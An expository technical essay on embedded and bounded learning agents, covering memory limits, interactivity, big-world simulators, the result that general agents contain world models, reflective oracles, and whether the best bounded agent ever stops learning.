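Suppose a robot has 1,000 bits of memory and sets aside 900 of them to record the contents of all 1,000. The whole memory has $2^{1000}$ possible contents and the record has only $2^{900}$, so on average each record must stand for $2^{100}$ different contents. A robot with a billion bits has the same problem, because the added memory must also be recorded, and any part of the memory has fewer possible contents than the whole.

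This calculation assumes that every combination of bits can occur. If the robot instead keeps ten identical copies of 100 bits, each copy is an exact model of the whole memory, including itself. But this robot can distinguish only as many situations as a robot with 100 bits. A self-similar agent can therefore have a complete model of its own memory, but only if most of that memory is redundant.

A better objection is that a model can describe how a world works without listing its current contents. A program can print its own complete source code, and Demski and Garrabrant use the same trick in one of their examples. Whole worlds can have short descriptions too. Conway's Game of Life is an endless grid of black and white cells. At each step, a black cell stays black if two or three of its eight neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black if exactly three are. This rule fits into 18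 bits, one for each combination of cell colour and number of black neighbours. An agent made of cells in the grid could store the rule and a simple starting pattern, and so have an exact description of the world that contains it.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. They call this logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A faster agent can work out more consequences, but its own computations are among the things it has to predict. To predict tomorrow's grid in Conway's Game of Life by applying the rule step by step, an agent inside the grid would have to simulate itself running the simulation, and finish before tomorrow. Life can also run any computer program, so no general method can work out the eventual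 fate of every pattern.

Self-reference causes a further problem, whatever the agent's capacity. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone who has to map the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate, however detailed. Similarly, a robot can't correctly predict which of two doors it will take if it always takes the one it didn't predict.

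The argument rules out an exact record of the present state of everything, but few tasks require one, so an embedded agent need not act badly. For example, a robot can find its dock without knowing the contents of its own memory chip.

### Counting what a small agent can do

A finite memory restricts an agent's behaviour whether or not the agent is embedded. Suppose a deterministic agent has four agent states and a fixed starting state. It chooses between two actions and receives one of two observations after each action. Its design assigns an action to each state, in one of $2^4$ ways, and a next state to each of the eight pairs of state and observation, in one of $4^8 = 2^{16}$ ways. There are therefore at most $2^{20}$ designs, or about a million.

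The agent makes its first decision before it has observed anything, its second after one of two observations, its third after one of four pairs of observations, and so on. Over five decisions it can face $1+2+4+8+16 = 31$ different observation histories, and a behaviour specifies one of two actions for each. There are therefore $2^{31}$ behaviours, or about two billion, and the four-state agent can produce at most one in 2,048 of them.

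Adding states helps only a little. An agent with eight states has at most $2^{56}$ designs, which is more than the number of behaviours over five decisions but less than the $2^{63}$ behaviours over six. Doubling the number of states from four to eight therefore adds only one decision to the length over which designs can outnumber behaviours.

An agent that can produce only a few of the possible behaviours may still be able to produce the best one. Suppose the observations are coin flips and the agent earns a reward whenever it repeats the observation before last. An agent with four states can earn the full reward, because it only has to remember the last two observations. If it had to repeat the observation before that one, it would need to remember three, which takes eight states, so a four-state agent would sometimes be wrong. Most behaviours are out of the four-state agent's reach in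 both tasks, so we can't tell from the number it can produce in which task it can be optimal.

### A world that runs its agents

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study worlds that can contain an agent of any finite size and still be larger than it. They call such a world a universal-local environment. It is universal because its dynamics can carry out any algorithm, given a suitable starting pattern, and local because the same rule updates every position based only on a finite neighbourhood. They use Conway's Game of Life, which has both properties, to show that such environments exist, but they don't suggest programming an agent in it.

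Locality lets us calculate how much an agent would have to know to predict its surroundings. In Conway's Game of Life, a cell's next colour depends on the 3-by-3 square around it, and its colour two steps ahead depends on a 5-by-5 square. Predicting a 10-by-10 block 100 steps ahead can require knowing the colours in a 210-by-210 square, which includes 44,000 cells outside the block.

An agent in this world is itself a group of cells. Lewandowski and colleagues call it an embedded automaton. Some of its cells hold the input $x$, some hold the output $y$, and the rest hold the internal state $\theta$, which corresponds to the agent state. As the world's rule updates these cells, it also carries out the agent's policy and update rule:

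$$y = \pi(x,\theta), \qquad \theta' = u(x,\theta).$$

Here the action depends on the latest input as well as the internal state, which changes the numbers in the counting example but not the conclusion. A four-state agent of this kind has at most $2^{24}$ designs, while five decisions, each made after an observation, allow $2^{62}$ behaviours.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an embedded automaton can be equivalent to an ordinary agent with memory acting in a POMDP with infinitely many environment states. The condition is that the input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect the internal state during one step of the agent, which may take several steps of the world. This result shows that at least some embedded agents have well-defined inputs and outputs, contrary to Demski and Garrabrant's view that embedded agents lack them. But the definition of an input is very broad.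 If a stray pattern hits the agent and scrambles its memory, the collision counts as an observation and the damage as an update.

The capacity proposition holds because the agent occupies finitely many cells. Its internal state can therefore take only finitely many values, which puts an upper limit on its capacity and means that it can't produce some input-output sequences. For example, if its input never changes, an agent with $m$ internal states must return to an earlier state within $m$ steps, so it can't produce a pattern with a period longer than $m$.

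Being embedded adds constraints beyond those that apply to any finite machine. No embedded agent can outgrow a universal-local environment, whereas an agent outside a finite MDP could in principle outgrow it, as the argument from scale assumes. An embedded agent also has a minimum size, so it can't read or change arbitrarily small parts of the world. And the world may take several steps to run one step of the agent, so the agent may always react late. Extra memory doesn't remove this delay, and might lengthen it if signals have to cross a larger agent.

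### Interactivity

A limit on capacity doesn't by itself show that an agent should keep adapting. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore propose a goal, called interactivity, that requires it. They use algorithmic complexity, where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that does so when given $y$. If $b_t$ is the agent's input and output at time $t$, its interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

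$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1}).$$

An agent's interactivity is how many fewer bits it takes to describe the agent's future when its past is known. Suppose that only the outputs vary and the future lasts $T = 1{,}000$ steps. An agent that always outputs 0 has an interactivity of about zero, because its future has a very short description even without the past. An agent that outputs coin flips also has an interactivity of about zero, because 1,000 new flips take about 1,000 bits to describe with or without the past. But an agent that stores 1,000 random bits and plays them in a loop has an interactivity of about 1,000 after the first round, because the next round takes about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch and almost none given the previous round.

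Their first theorem puts the highest achievable interactivity between two limits that both grow with the agent's capacity $C$:

$$\alpha C - O(1) < \max \mathbb{I}_T \le C + O(1),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fraction below 1 and $O(1)$ stands for a constant that doesn't depend on the agent. For the lower limit, they describe an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its recent history and the rest to simulate a smaller agent. It goes through every possible future of length $T$ and picks the next output that leads to the highest interactivity. A larger agent can therefore always achieve more, and no finite agent can achieve everything.

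The proof of the upper limit has a gap because it treats the agent's behaviour as something the agent generates, when this behaviour also includes inputs from the environment. If a transmitter outside the agent keeps repeating the same million random bits, the inputs alone give even an agent with a single internal state about a million bits of interactivity over a horizon of a million steps. The upper limit still holds if the agent receives only its own outputs as inputs, as in Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment.

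No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so for learning agents they replace it with prediction error. The agent has a predictor, with parameters $\theta$, that estimates the discounted sum of its future inputs and outputs. Let $\delta_{t+k}(\theta)$ be the predictor's temporal-difference error at step $t+k$, which measures how far its successive estimates disagree. The agent-relative interactivity is approximately

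$$\hat{\mathbb{I}}_T \approx \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\left[\,\delta_{t+k}^2(\theta_{t-1}) - \delta_{t+k}^2(\theta_{t+k-1})\,\right].$$

The first term is the error of a predictor frozen at the start, and the second is the error of one that keeps learning. If the frozen predictor's squared errors add up to 50 and the learning predictor's add up to 20, the interactivity is 30. To score well, an agent has to seek out experience that it can't predict yet but can quickly learn to predict.

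The second theorem states that an agent that maximises interactivity is limited by its capacity and is suboptimal if it stops learning. If the predictor stops learning, the two terms are equal, so interactivity is zero. If the policy stops changing, the agent's behaviour becomes regular enough for the predictor to learn it completely, and further learning brings no improvement.

### How far the theorems reach

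The result about learning follows almost directly from the choice of goal, since interactivity measures how much learning improves the agent's predictions. With an ordinary reward, the result can fail even in the same infinite world. If an agent in Life earns a reward of 1 for every step on which its output cell is white, the best policy is to output white forever, and the agent loses nothing by never learning anything else. The household robot that docks when its battery is low can also keep a fixed policy, even though it is part of the house.

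The theorem also uses a broad definition of learning for automata, under which an automaton stops learning only if its internal state never changes again. The agent that plays 1,000 stored bits in a loop counts as still learning because its state changes to keep track of its place, although most people would say it is only replaying a recording. For agents of this kind, the theorem shows that memory is useful, but not that an agent should never settle on a policy.

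Lewandowski and colleagues call their claim that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation a thesis, because it is speculative. They also speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity has the capacity to learn any behaviour that requires no more than that level, including behaviour that maximises an external reward. If this were true, interactivity would be a useful test of learning algorithms even for people who don't care about it as a goal.

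### Linear and nonlinear networks

The experiment has no external environment. The agent observes only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and chooses the next one. At each step it simulates ten further actions and measures how much better a predictor would do on them if it kept learning than if it were frozen. It then adjusts its policy to increase that difference. The predictor is linear, so each of its outputs is a weighted sum of its inputs. The policy is a deep network that either has only linear layers or uses ReLU units, which make it nonlinear by replacing negative numbers with zero.

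The deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, while that of the ReLU networks collapsed. The linear policy learned actions that rose and fell in slowly changing waves. A fixed linear predictor could track these waves briefly, but only one that kept learning could track them for long. The ReLU policy's actions had no predictable pattern. Wider linear networks did slightly better than narrow ones, and deeper ones did much better.

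Nonlinear networks may still be able to keep adapting. The set-up favours the linear policy because a linear predictor has the right form to predict the discounted sum of the actions that a linear policy generates. The training method also has to trace the effect of each weight through ten imagined actions and up to four layers, which Lewandowski and colleagues compare to training a network with 40 layers. They think the resulting instability may explain part of the difference.

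The benefit of depth is also weak evidence about capacity. A stack of linear layers computes the same thing as a single linear layer, so adding layers of the same width doesn't let the network represent any new policy. The extra layers add weights and let the policy change faster during training, which is useful for this goal, but the theorems are about how many behaviours an agent can produce.

### Limits that the experimenter imposes

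An experimenter can also create a big world by restricting the agent. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, limit how much information the agent state $U_t$ carries about the history $H_t$. If $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, an agent of capacity $c$ must satisfy

$$I(H_t; U_t) \le c$$

at all times. A robot that stores its last eight coin flips has used eight bits of capacity, while one that stores eight copies of the same flip has used one.

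The agent makes predictions but takes no actions that affect the world. Its error is the average gap between its predicted probabilities for the next observation and the probabilities given the whole history. Kumar and colleagues split this error exactly into two parts. Forgetting is useful information that the agent had and then dropped, and implasticity is useful information in the latest observation that it failed to store. Information is useful if it helps predict the future, so forgetting the past adds no error when the past has no bearing on what comes next.

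They require, as one of two conditions on a simulated world, that the best agent of any finite capacity never stops learning. They admit that this doesn't follow from a limit on capacity alone. If every part of the history is equally informative about the future, an agent with a full memory may do just as well by ignoring new observations as by replacing old ones. A designer therefore has to choose a world in which recent information is more informative than old information.

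The other requirement is that extra capacity keeps paying off. If $\mathcal{L}(c)$ is the lowest error achievable with capacity $c$, a world is $k$-complex if

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{c^k}\right),$$

which means that the error falls in proportion to $1/c^k$, up to constant factors. When $k = 1$, an agent with ten times the capacity can achieve about a tenth of the error. In many classical problems, the error instead falls exponentially, as it does in Leung's small worlds, and soon there is almost nothing left for a larger agent to gain.

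Kumar and colleagues describe this requirement as having no diminishing returns, but that description holds only for ratios of error. Suppose the error is exactly $1/c$. Raising the capacity from 1 to 10 removes 0.9 of error, raising it from 10 to 100 removes 0.09, and the next tenfold increase removes 0.009. An owner who values each unit of error equally would soon stop paying for more capacity. A $k$-complex world is too big for every finite agent, since none reaches zero error, but a large enough agent can get arbitrarily close to zero.

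Their example of a big world is Rule 110, a one-dimensional cellular automaton in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Like Life, it can run any program if it has infinitely many cells. They simulated a ring of 32 cells, of which the agent saw 16, and trained neural networks to predict those 16 cells up to 16 steps ahead. The hidden cells can affect only the two visible cells at the edges after one step, but all 16 after eight steps. For the longer-range predictions, doubling a network's size roughly halved its error. Some networks gradually lost their ability to learn, and a method that pulls the weights back towards their starting values helped to prevent this.

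The simulated world is much smaller than the one it is meant to represent. It runs for 100 steps from the binary form of the number 1, then for 100 steps from the binary form of 2, and so on. An agent could calculate every later observation exactly by storing the eight-bit rule, the current starting number and the current step, which together take fewer than 50 bits. Kumar and colleagues recognise that an agent with unbounded capacity could do something like this, but a small agent could too. The networks made errors because they received only the current observation and had to learn the rule from examples. Their errors fell with size in the required way, but this doesn't show that the best possible agent's error would do the same.

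Lewandowski and colleagues object to imposed limits on practical grounds. Outside simple cases, experimenters can't easily measure how much information a network's state carries about its history, so they can't easily limit it either. A fixed limit also prevents researchers from making agents larger, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning. In Lewandowski and colleagues' setting, an agent can grow freely and the world still exceeds its capacity. One advantage of imposed limits is that Kumar and colleagues can give the agent an external task and vary its capacity to see what it gains. Interactivity, by contrast, depends so much on the agent's own predictor that it is difficult to interpret as success at anything else.

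### Why broad competence requires a model

If an agent could do well without a model of the world, the fact that no complete model fits inside it would hardly matter. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this escape is closed to agents that are competent at a wide range of long goals. They consider an agent that receives a goal, such as reaching certain states in a certain order. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then work out an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ in the environment, with an error of at most

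$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method uses goals that offer a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot's moves east from a certain cell succeed with probability 0.9. The experimenter asks it to make 100 such moves, returning to the cell in between. The robot's first action determines whether it must succeed at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. It should bet on more than $k$ successes when $k$ is small and on at most $k$ when $k$ is large. An optimal robot switches at $k = 90$, so the experimenter can infer the probability 0.9 from its choices, even if the robot never states it and its designers never gave it an explicit model.

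An imperfect robot may switch at a somewhat different point. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the error in estimating a probability of 0.9 is at most about 0.045. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate needs goals about nine times as deep for the same guarantee. The bound is less informative about rare events. With the same $\delta$ and $n$, it allows an error of almost 0.005 for a transition with probability 0.001, so the agent may know almost nothing about that transition.

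Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need a model of their environment. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind can have a policy from which one can derive no useful bound on any transition probability. The theorem also doesn't cover a robot that only has to dock when its battery is low, because the robot pursues one goal.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the environment state and acts deterministically. A universal-local environment doesn't meet these assumptions because it is infinite, nor does one with a staircase that the robot can go down but not back up. The theorem requires competence at every goal up to depth $n$, but the proof uses only $n$ goals. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens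 and colleagues' agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may act at random and may see only part of the environment state, provided that $\delta$ is below 1/2. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In that case, the agent can move at random until it has made the required number of attempts. Its only informed decision is the first one, when it chooses between the two bets, and for that it needs to know the odds but not which state it is in.

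This works because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world at all. The proof also relies on having no penalty for delay, since random movement can take a very long time. It therefore doesn't cover a household robot whose owners want tasks done quickly, and what such a robot would have to know about hidden parts of the house remains an open question.

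These theorems limit how inaccurate the agent's knowledge can be, but they don't determine how much memory it takes up. A model of Life could be an 18-bit rule, while a model of a house full of irregular objects might be too large for any robot. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. If greater capacity lets an embedded agent learn a better model, the agent can be competent at a wider range of goals. Where the world has no short description, an agent much smaller than the world has to be competent at fewer goals or use a coarser description.

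### Agents that predict themselves

Self-reference, like size, is an obstacle to a complete model, and it is most serious when agents try to predict each other. A Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the truth if its prior gives the truth any positive weight, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. Two agents can't easily meet this condition at the same time. Suppose agent 1 has a list of policies that agent 2 might follow, and agent 2 has a similar list for agent 1. Each works out its best policy given its list, but that policy may be missing from the other's list. If agent 2 adds the missing policy, its beliefs change. Its own best policy may then change too, and the new one may be missing from agent 1's list. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a set of hypotheses large enough to contain the agents that reason with it.

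AIXI doesn't solve this problem, because it considers only environments that a program can approximate in a particular way, and no program can approximate AIXI in that way. Its candidate environments therefore exclude any that contain another AIXI agent. Leike gives a formal solution that uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probability that a program will produce a given output, even if the program consults the same oracle. When either definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. The robot that always takes the door it is predicted not to take then takes each door half the time, so a prediction of 50% is correct. Leike shows that agents that use Thompson sampling over a suitable set of hypotheses come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

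Those agents still treat themselves as separate from the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation from the agent's beliefs. Its embedded Bayesian agent considers a set of possible universes, each of which specifies how the agent and everything else behave. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and updates its beliefs after each.

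A robot is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against another robot that may run the same software. It considers two universes equally likely. In one, each robot cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other, each cooperates with probability 0.1. If the robot ignores its own choice as evidence, it gives the other robot a 50% chance of cooperating. If it treats its choice as evidence about which universe it is in, that chance becomes $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ when it cooperates and 0.18 when it defects. Each robot gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The embedded robot, which counts its choice as evidence, therefore expects $0.82 \times 3 = 2.46$ from cooperating and $0.18 \times 5 + 0.82 \times 1 = 1.72$ from defecting, so it cooperates. A robot that kept the chance at 50% whatever it did would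 defect, because it would expect 3 from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating.

This reasoning depends on a disputed view of rational choice. Meulemans and colleagues adopt evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes. Since one robot's choice doesn't affect the other's, causal decision theory recommends defection even between exact copies. Meulemans and colleagues reply that agents often resemble each other for good reasons, such as shared software, and that a prior that favours simple universes makes this likely, because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs.

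Predicting one's own actions doesn't by itself solve the grain-of-truth problem. Meulemans and colleagues discuss Joint AIXI, an agent by Wyeth and Hutter that also predicts its actions and observations together, but whose own behaviour falls outside its set of hypotheses, so it fails to learn from certain sequences. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by extending the reflective-oracle approach to whole universes. They also construct an alternative to the oracle, a universal predictor that can reason about programs that use the same predictor.

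These constructions show that an agent can consistently include itself in its model of the world despite the paradoxes of self-reference. But they do so by removing the limit on capacity. The agents weigh every computable universe and plan optimally given those weights, and their predictions are guaranteed to converge only if the prior gives the true universe some weight. Demski and Garrabrant likewise criticize earlier agents based on reflective oracles for needing unlimited processing power. A household robot could store only a few candidate universes, with no guarantee that its own was among them.

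## Whether the best bounded agent ever stops learning

Suppose a signal endlessly repeats a pattern of 100 ones followed by 100 zeros. At each step an agent predicts the next value, and its loss is the square of its error. The agent can store only one number, which it also uses as its prediction.

If the agent never changes the number, its best choice is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 a step. If it instead moves the number a tenth of the way towards each value it sees, its error is about 1 just after each switch and shrinks by 10% a step. The squared errors are then about 1, 0.81, 0.66 and so on, which add up to about 5.3, so the average loss over the 100 steps is about 0.053. An agent that can count to 200 can avoid errors altogether.

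The rule behind this signal never changes, but an agent that keeps adjusting, called a tracker, does much better than any agent that settles on one number. With step sizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which satisfy the conditions of the Q-learning theorem, the agent would approach 0.5 and then lose about 0.25 per step. Tracking helps here because the agent has too little memory to count.

As the patternless list of lights showed, tracking also requires the near future to resemble the recent past. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) calls this property temporal coherence. If each value were an independent coin flip, always predicting 0.5 would still lose 0.25 a step, while the tracker would lose about 0.263 because it would adjust its predictions to noise.

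### Tracking in worlds that never change

*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) tests tracking in two environments with fixed rules. In the first, the Black and White problem, an agent wanders at random around a circle of 20 cells, black on one side and white on the other. At each step it looks at the colour of its cell with probability 1/2, and otherwise moves one cell left or right. It must predict each colour before seeing it. Its only memory is a weight $w$, from which it computes the probability of white as $1/(1+e^{-w})$.

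An agent that settles on one prediction can do no better than 1/2, because it spends equal time on each side. But it makes only one move between looks on average, so if each side has ten cells, the next colour matches the last one about 94% of the time. The agent's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct colour. Always predicting 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit per look, and assigning the last colour a probability of 0.94 reduces the average loss to about 0.32 bits.

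Sutton and colleagues found that trackers with suitable step sizes had a lower loss than the best fixed prediction. The best step size was large, around 5, and depended on how often the agent looked. With a step size of 5, a tracker that starts at $w = 0$ and sees three white cells in a row assigns white a probability of 0.96. After one black cell, that probability falls to 0.16.

The second environment was Go on a 5-by-5 board, which has about 850 billion arrangements of black stones, white stones and empty points. Both agents valued positions with a weighted sum of features and learned the weights with TD(0). The converging agent learned through self-play before the game and then kept its weights fixed. The tracking agent learned through self-play during the game, so it could fit its weights to the positions likely to come up next. It won more games, although the converging agent had somewhat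 more training experience. Koop, whose thesis also covers Go, describes the improvement over the best static solution as dramatic.

This case is more realistic than a circle of coloured cells, but the comparison favours the tracking agent because it can compute during the game. A program with fixed weights could use the same time to search ahead. Separating the benefit of tracking from the benefit of extra computation during the game would require giving both agents equal computing time.

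Sutton and colleagues also applied IDBD, a method that learns the step size from experience. It had a large long-term effect on performance in the Black and White problem, but only a small effect in a similar problem where the agent could converge. The reason is that a poor step size can do lasting harm when the agent can't converge. On the repeating signal, for example, a step size of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.053 per step, while a step size of 1, which repeats the last value, gives a loss of 0.01, and this difference never goes away. When an agent can converge, a poor schedule of step sizes often only delays the same final result.

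*Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* gives another reason to track in a fixed environment. The agent is estimating the values of its own policy, so those values change as the policy improves. This reason is weaker because it no longer applies once the policy stops improving.

### A definition of learning that never ends

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* formalizes the claim that the best agents never stop learning. An agent basis $\Lambda_B$ is any non-empty set of agents. A learning rule $\sigma$ selects one member of the basis after each history. The basis generates an agent $\lambda$ if some learning rule reproduces its behaviour, so that $\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h)$ for every history $h$ that can occur. For a neural network of a given design, the basis might contain one agent for each setting of the weights, and the learning rule might be gradient descent.

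The agent reaches the basis if, after some possible history, it behaves like one member of the basis for ever:

$$\exists h \;\; \exists \lambda_B \in \Lambda_B \;\; \forall h' : \quad \lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh'),$$

where $h'$ is any continuation that can follow $h$. A continual learning agent is one that the basis generates but that never reaches it. A problem is a continual reinforcement-learning problem if every agent that performs best, out of a given set $\Lambda$ of available agents, is a continual learning agent.

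The paper illustrates this with an environment that switches at random among ten MDPs, which share the same grid of states but have different walls and rewards. The environment switches with probability 0.001 at each step, so each MDP lasts about 1,000 steps on average, and the agent doesn't observe which one is active. The basis contains every policy that acts at random 15% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest value in some table. Each of the ten MDPs has a different optimal policy, so no single policy in the basis is best for long.

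The experiment compared two Q-learning agents over 250 runs. One kept its step size at 0.1, and the other gradually reduced it to zero. The agent with the constant step size earned more reward on average, a result the paper calls unsurprising. Neither agent had the memory to store ten tables and work out which one to use. An agent that did might beat both without learning new values after its first few visits to each MDP.

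Under the definition, that agent would still be a continual learner, because it would keep switching between members of the basis. The repeating signal is a clearer example of this problem. Let the basis contain every agent that always predicts the same number, and let $\Lambda$ contain every agent that switches among them. The best agent in $\Lambda$ then counts to 200. It switches between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever, so the repeating signal is a continual reinforcement-learning problem, even though the counter has nothing left to learn. If we add the counter to the basis, the same signal is no longer a continual reinforcement-learning problem.

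Even an agent that always takes action A counts as a continual learner under a suitable basis. Suppose the basis contains one agent that takes A on even steps and B on odd steps, and another that does the reverse. A learning rule has to switch between them at every step to always take A.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this dependence and proves that, except in a special case, every continual reinforcement-learning problem stops being one under some other basis. It argues that any definition of learning or convergence needs some reference object, and that hardware and design restrict the choice in practice. This is a reasonable defence for a team that has already chosen a neural network and wants to know whether to keep training it. It is less helpful for the general question of whether the best bounded agent stops learning, because the answer depends partly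 on which of the agent's changes we decide to call learning.

### When memory is too small to settle

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* focuses on limits on information and distinguishes two reasons an agent might never stop learning. The environment may offer nothing fixed to learn, for example if someone keeps replacing the coins whose biases the agent is trying to estimate. There may also be something fixed to learn that the agent can't store.

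An agent with unlimited memory and a fixed target can eventually stop learning. Suppose the target is one of 1,024 equally likely rules, which takes 10 bits to specify. The monograph cites a bound under which the best possible predictor's average regret, relative to a predictor that knew the rule from the start, is at most $10/T$ bits after $T$ steps. After 1,000 steps, that is at most 0.01 bits a step.

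A bounded agent instead faces the problem

$$\max_{u,\pi}\ \bar r_{u,\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_t\, \mathbb{H}(U_t) \le C,$$

where $\bar r_{u,\pi}$ is the average reward under update rule $u$ and policy $\pi$, $U_t$ is the agent state and $C$ is the capacity. The entropy $\mathbb{H}(U_t)$ is roughly the average number of bits needed to record the agent state. A memory with two equally likely contents has an entropy of 1 bit, but if one of them occurs 99% of the time, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits.

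The simplest case in the monograph is a sequence of bits in which each bit differs from the previous one with a fixed but unknown probability $p$. The agent earns 1 for each correct prediction. Suppose $p$ is 0.1 with probability 0.8, and 0.9 with probability 0.2. An agent with unlimited memory soon learns the value of $p$ and is then right 90% of the time. An agent with one bit of memory can store the latest bit and predict that the next one will be the same, which makes it right $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ of the time on average. No deterministic one-bit agent does better, so even after unlimited experience, such an agent earns on average at least 0.16 less per step than the agent with unlimited memory.

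An agent with one bit of memory can sometimes do better than storing the latest bit, although the monograph states that this is the best use of one bit in general. If $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, an agent that stores only the latest bit is right half the time. A better agent stores its next prediction instead. It predicts 1 every time, except immediately after a correct prediction of 1, when it predicts 0. For a given $p$, it is right a fraction $(1+p)/(2(2-p))$ of the time, which averages about 54%. An unlimited agent would be right 75% of the time, so the main conclusion, that regret persists, still holds.

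The example does not strongly support the claim that limited memory rewards endless adaptation. The monograph describes the one-bit agent as pursuing a changing target, the latest bit. But the unlimited agent also needs the latest bit to make its prediction. The memory limit prevents the one-bit agent from learning $p$, but it doesn't require any updating that the unlimited agent could avoid.

A second case in the monograph supports the claim better. An agent predicts electricity prices, which follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A large network that takes the season as an input can learn both patterns and then stop learning. A small network that can hold only one pattern does better if it relearns the current pattern each season. It keeps learning because its memory is limited, as with the robot that could remember only one cleaning rule.

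Less memory doesn't always call for faster tracking, however. In another of the monograph's examples, an agent keeps a running estimate of a value that drifts at random, and it can store the estimate only to limited precision. Having less memory makes the agent's errors larger, but it doesn't change the best step size, which depends on the drift and the noise in the observations.

A limit on computation can also favour an agent that stops learning. The monograph's general objective caps the computation an agent may use at each step, and updating a network's weights uses some of it. A frozen agent could use that computation to run a larger network instead, so an agent under such a cap should continue learning only if its updates help more than the larger network would.

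### A learner is also a fixed machine

By the definition given at the start, a bounded agent's state includes everything about it that can change. The tracker's state is its stored number $w$. Its update rule adds $0.1(o-w)$ to $w$ after each observation $o$, and its policy is to predict $w$. Neither the rule nor the policy ever changes. We can therefore say either that the tracker never stops learning or that it has always followed the same fixed procedure. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so no experiment could show that only one is right.

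Abel and colleagues propose two definitions of convergence for bounded agents that don't require separating learned parameters from other memory. The first concerns behaviour. The minimal size of an agent from time $t$ is the smallest number of agent states that can reproduce everything it may do from then on:

$$c_t(\lambda,e) = \min\{\, n : \forall h \text{ with } |h| \ge t,\ \exists \lambda_n\ \forall h',\ \lambda(hh') = \lambda_n(hh') \,\},$$

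where $\lambda_n$ is an agent with $n$ states, and $h$ and $hh'$ are histories that can occur. This number never increases with $t$, and its limit $c_\infty$ is the limiting size. An agent that ends up always pulling the same lever has a limiting size of 1. In an MDP, an agent that settles on a rule from states to actions needs at most one agent state per environment state.

The second definition concerns performance. It compares pairs of moments at which the agent is in the same agent state, and takes the largest difference in its future performance $v$:

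$$\delta_t(\lambda,e) = \sup_{(h,h')} \left|\, v(\lambda,e \mid h) - v(\lambda,e \mid hh') \,\right|,$$

where $h$ has at least $t$ steps and the agent is in the same state after $h$ as after $hh'$. The limit $\delta_\infty$ is the limiting distortion. It resembles the distortion in Dong and colleagues' bound, but it uses the agent's own performance instead of the best achievable.

Both definitions apply to the repeating signal. A finite machine must round its stored number. With ordinary computer precision, the tracker with step size 0.1 settles into a cycle of 200 different predictions after a few repetitions. Reproducing them takes 200 states, one for each position in the cycle. The counter also needs 200 states, because it must store how many steps remain before the next switch. In the table below, performance is the next reward, which is minus the squared error.

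| Agent | Average loss | Limiting size | Limiting distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Tracker with step size 0.1 | 0.053 | 200 | 0 |
| Tracker with step size 1 | 0.01 | 2 | 1 |
| Counter | 0 | 200 | 0 |

An agent's limiting size doesn't distinguish the slower tracker, which adjusts its number for ever, from the counter, which has nothing left to learn. Every bounded agent converges by the first definition, because a whole number that never increases and never falls below 1 must eventually stop changing. Limiting size therefore measures how complicated an agent's eventual behaviour is, but can't show that an agent never settles.

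The slower tracker has no distortion, because each value of its stored number occurs at only one point in the cycle. The faster tracker is in the same agent state after the first 1 in a run as after the last. Its next prediction is right in the first case and wrong in the second, so its distortion is 1. Its average loss is still much lower than the slower tracker's. If we measured performance by long-run average reward instead, all four agents would have a distortion of 0.

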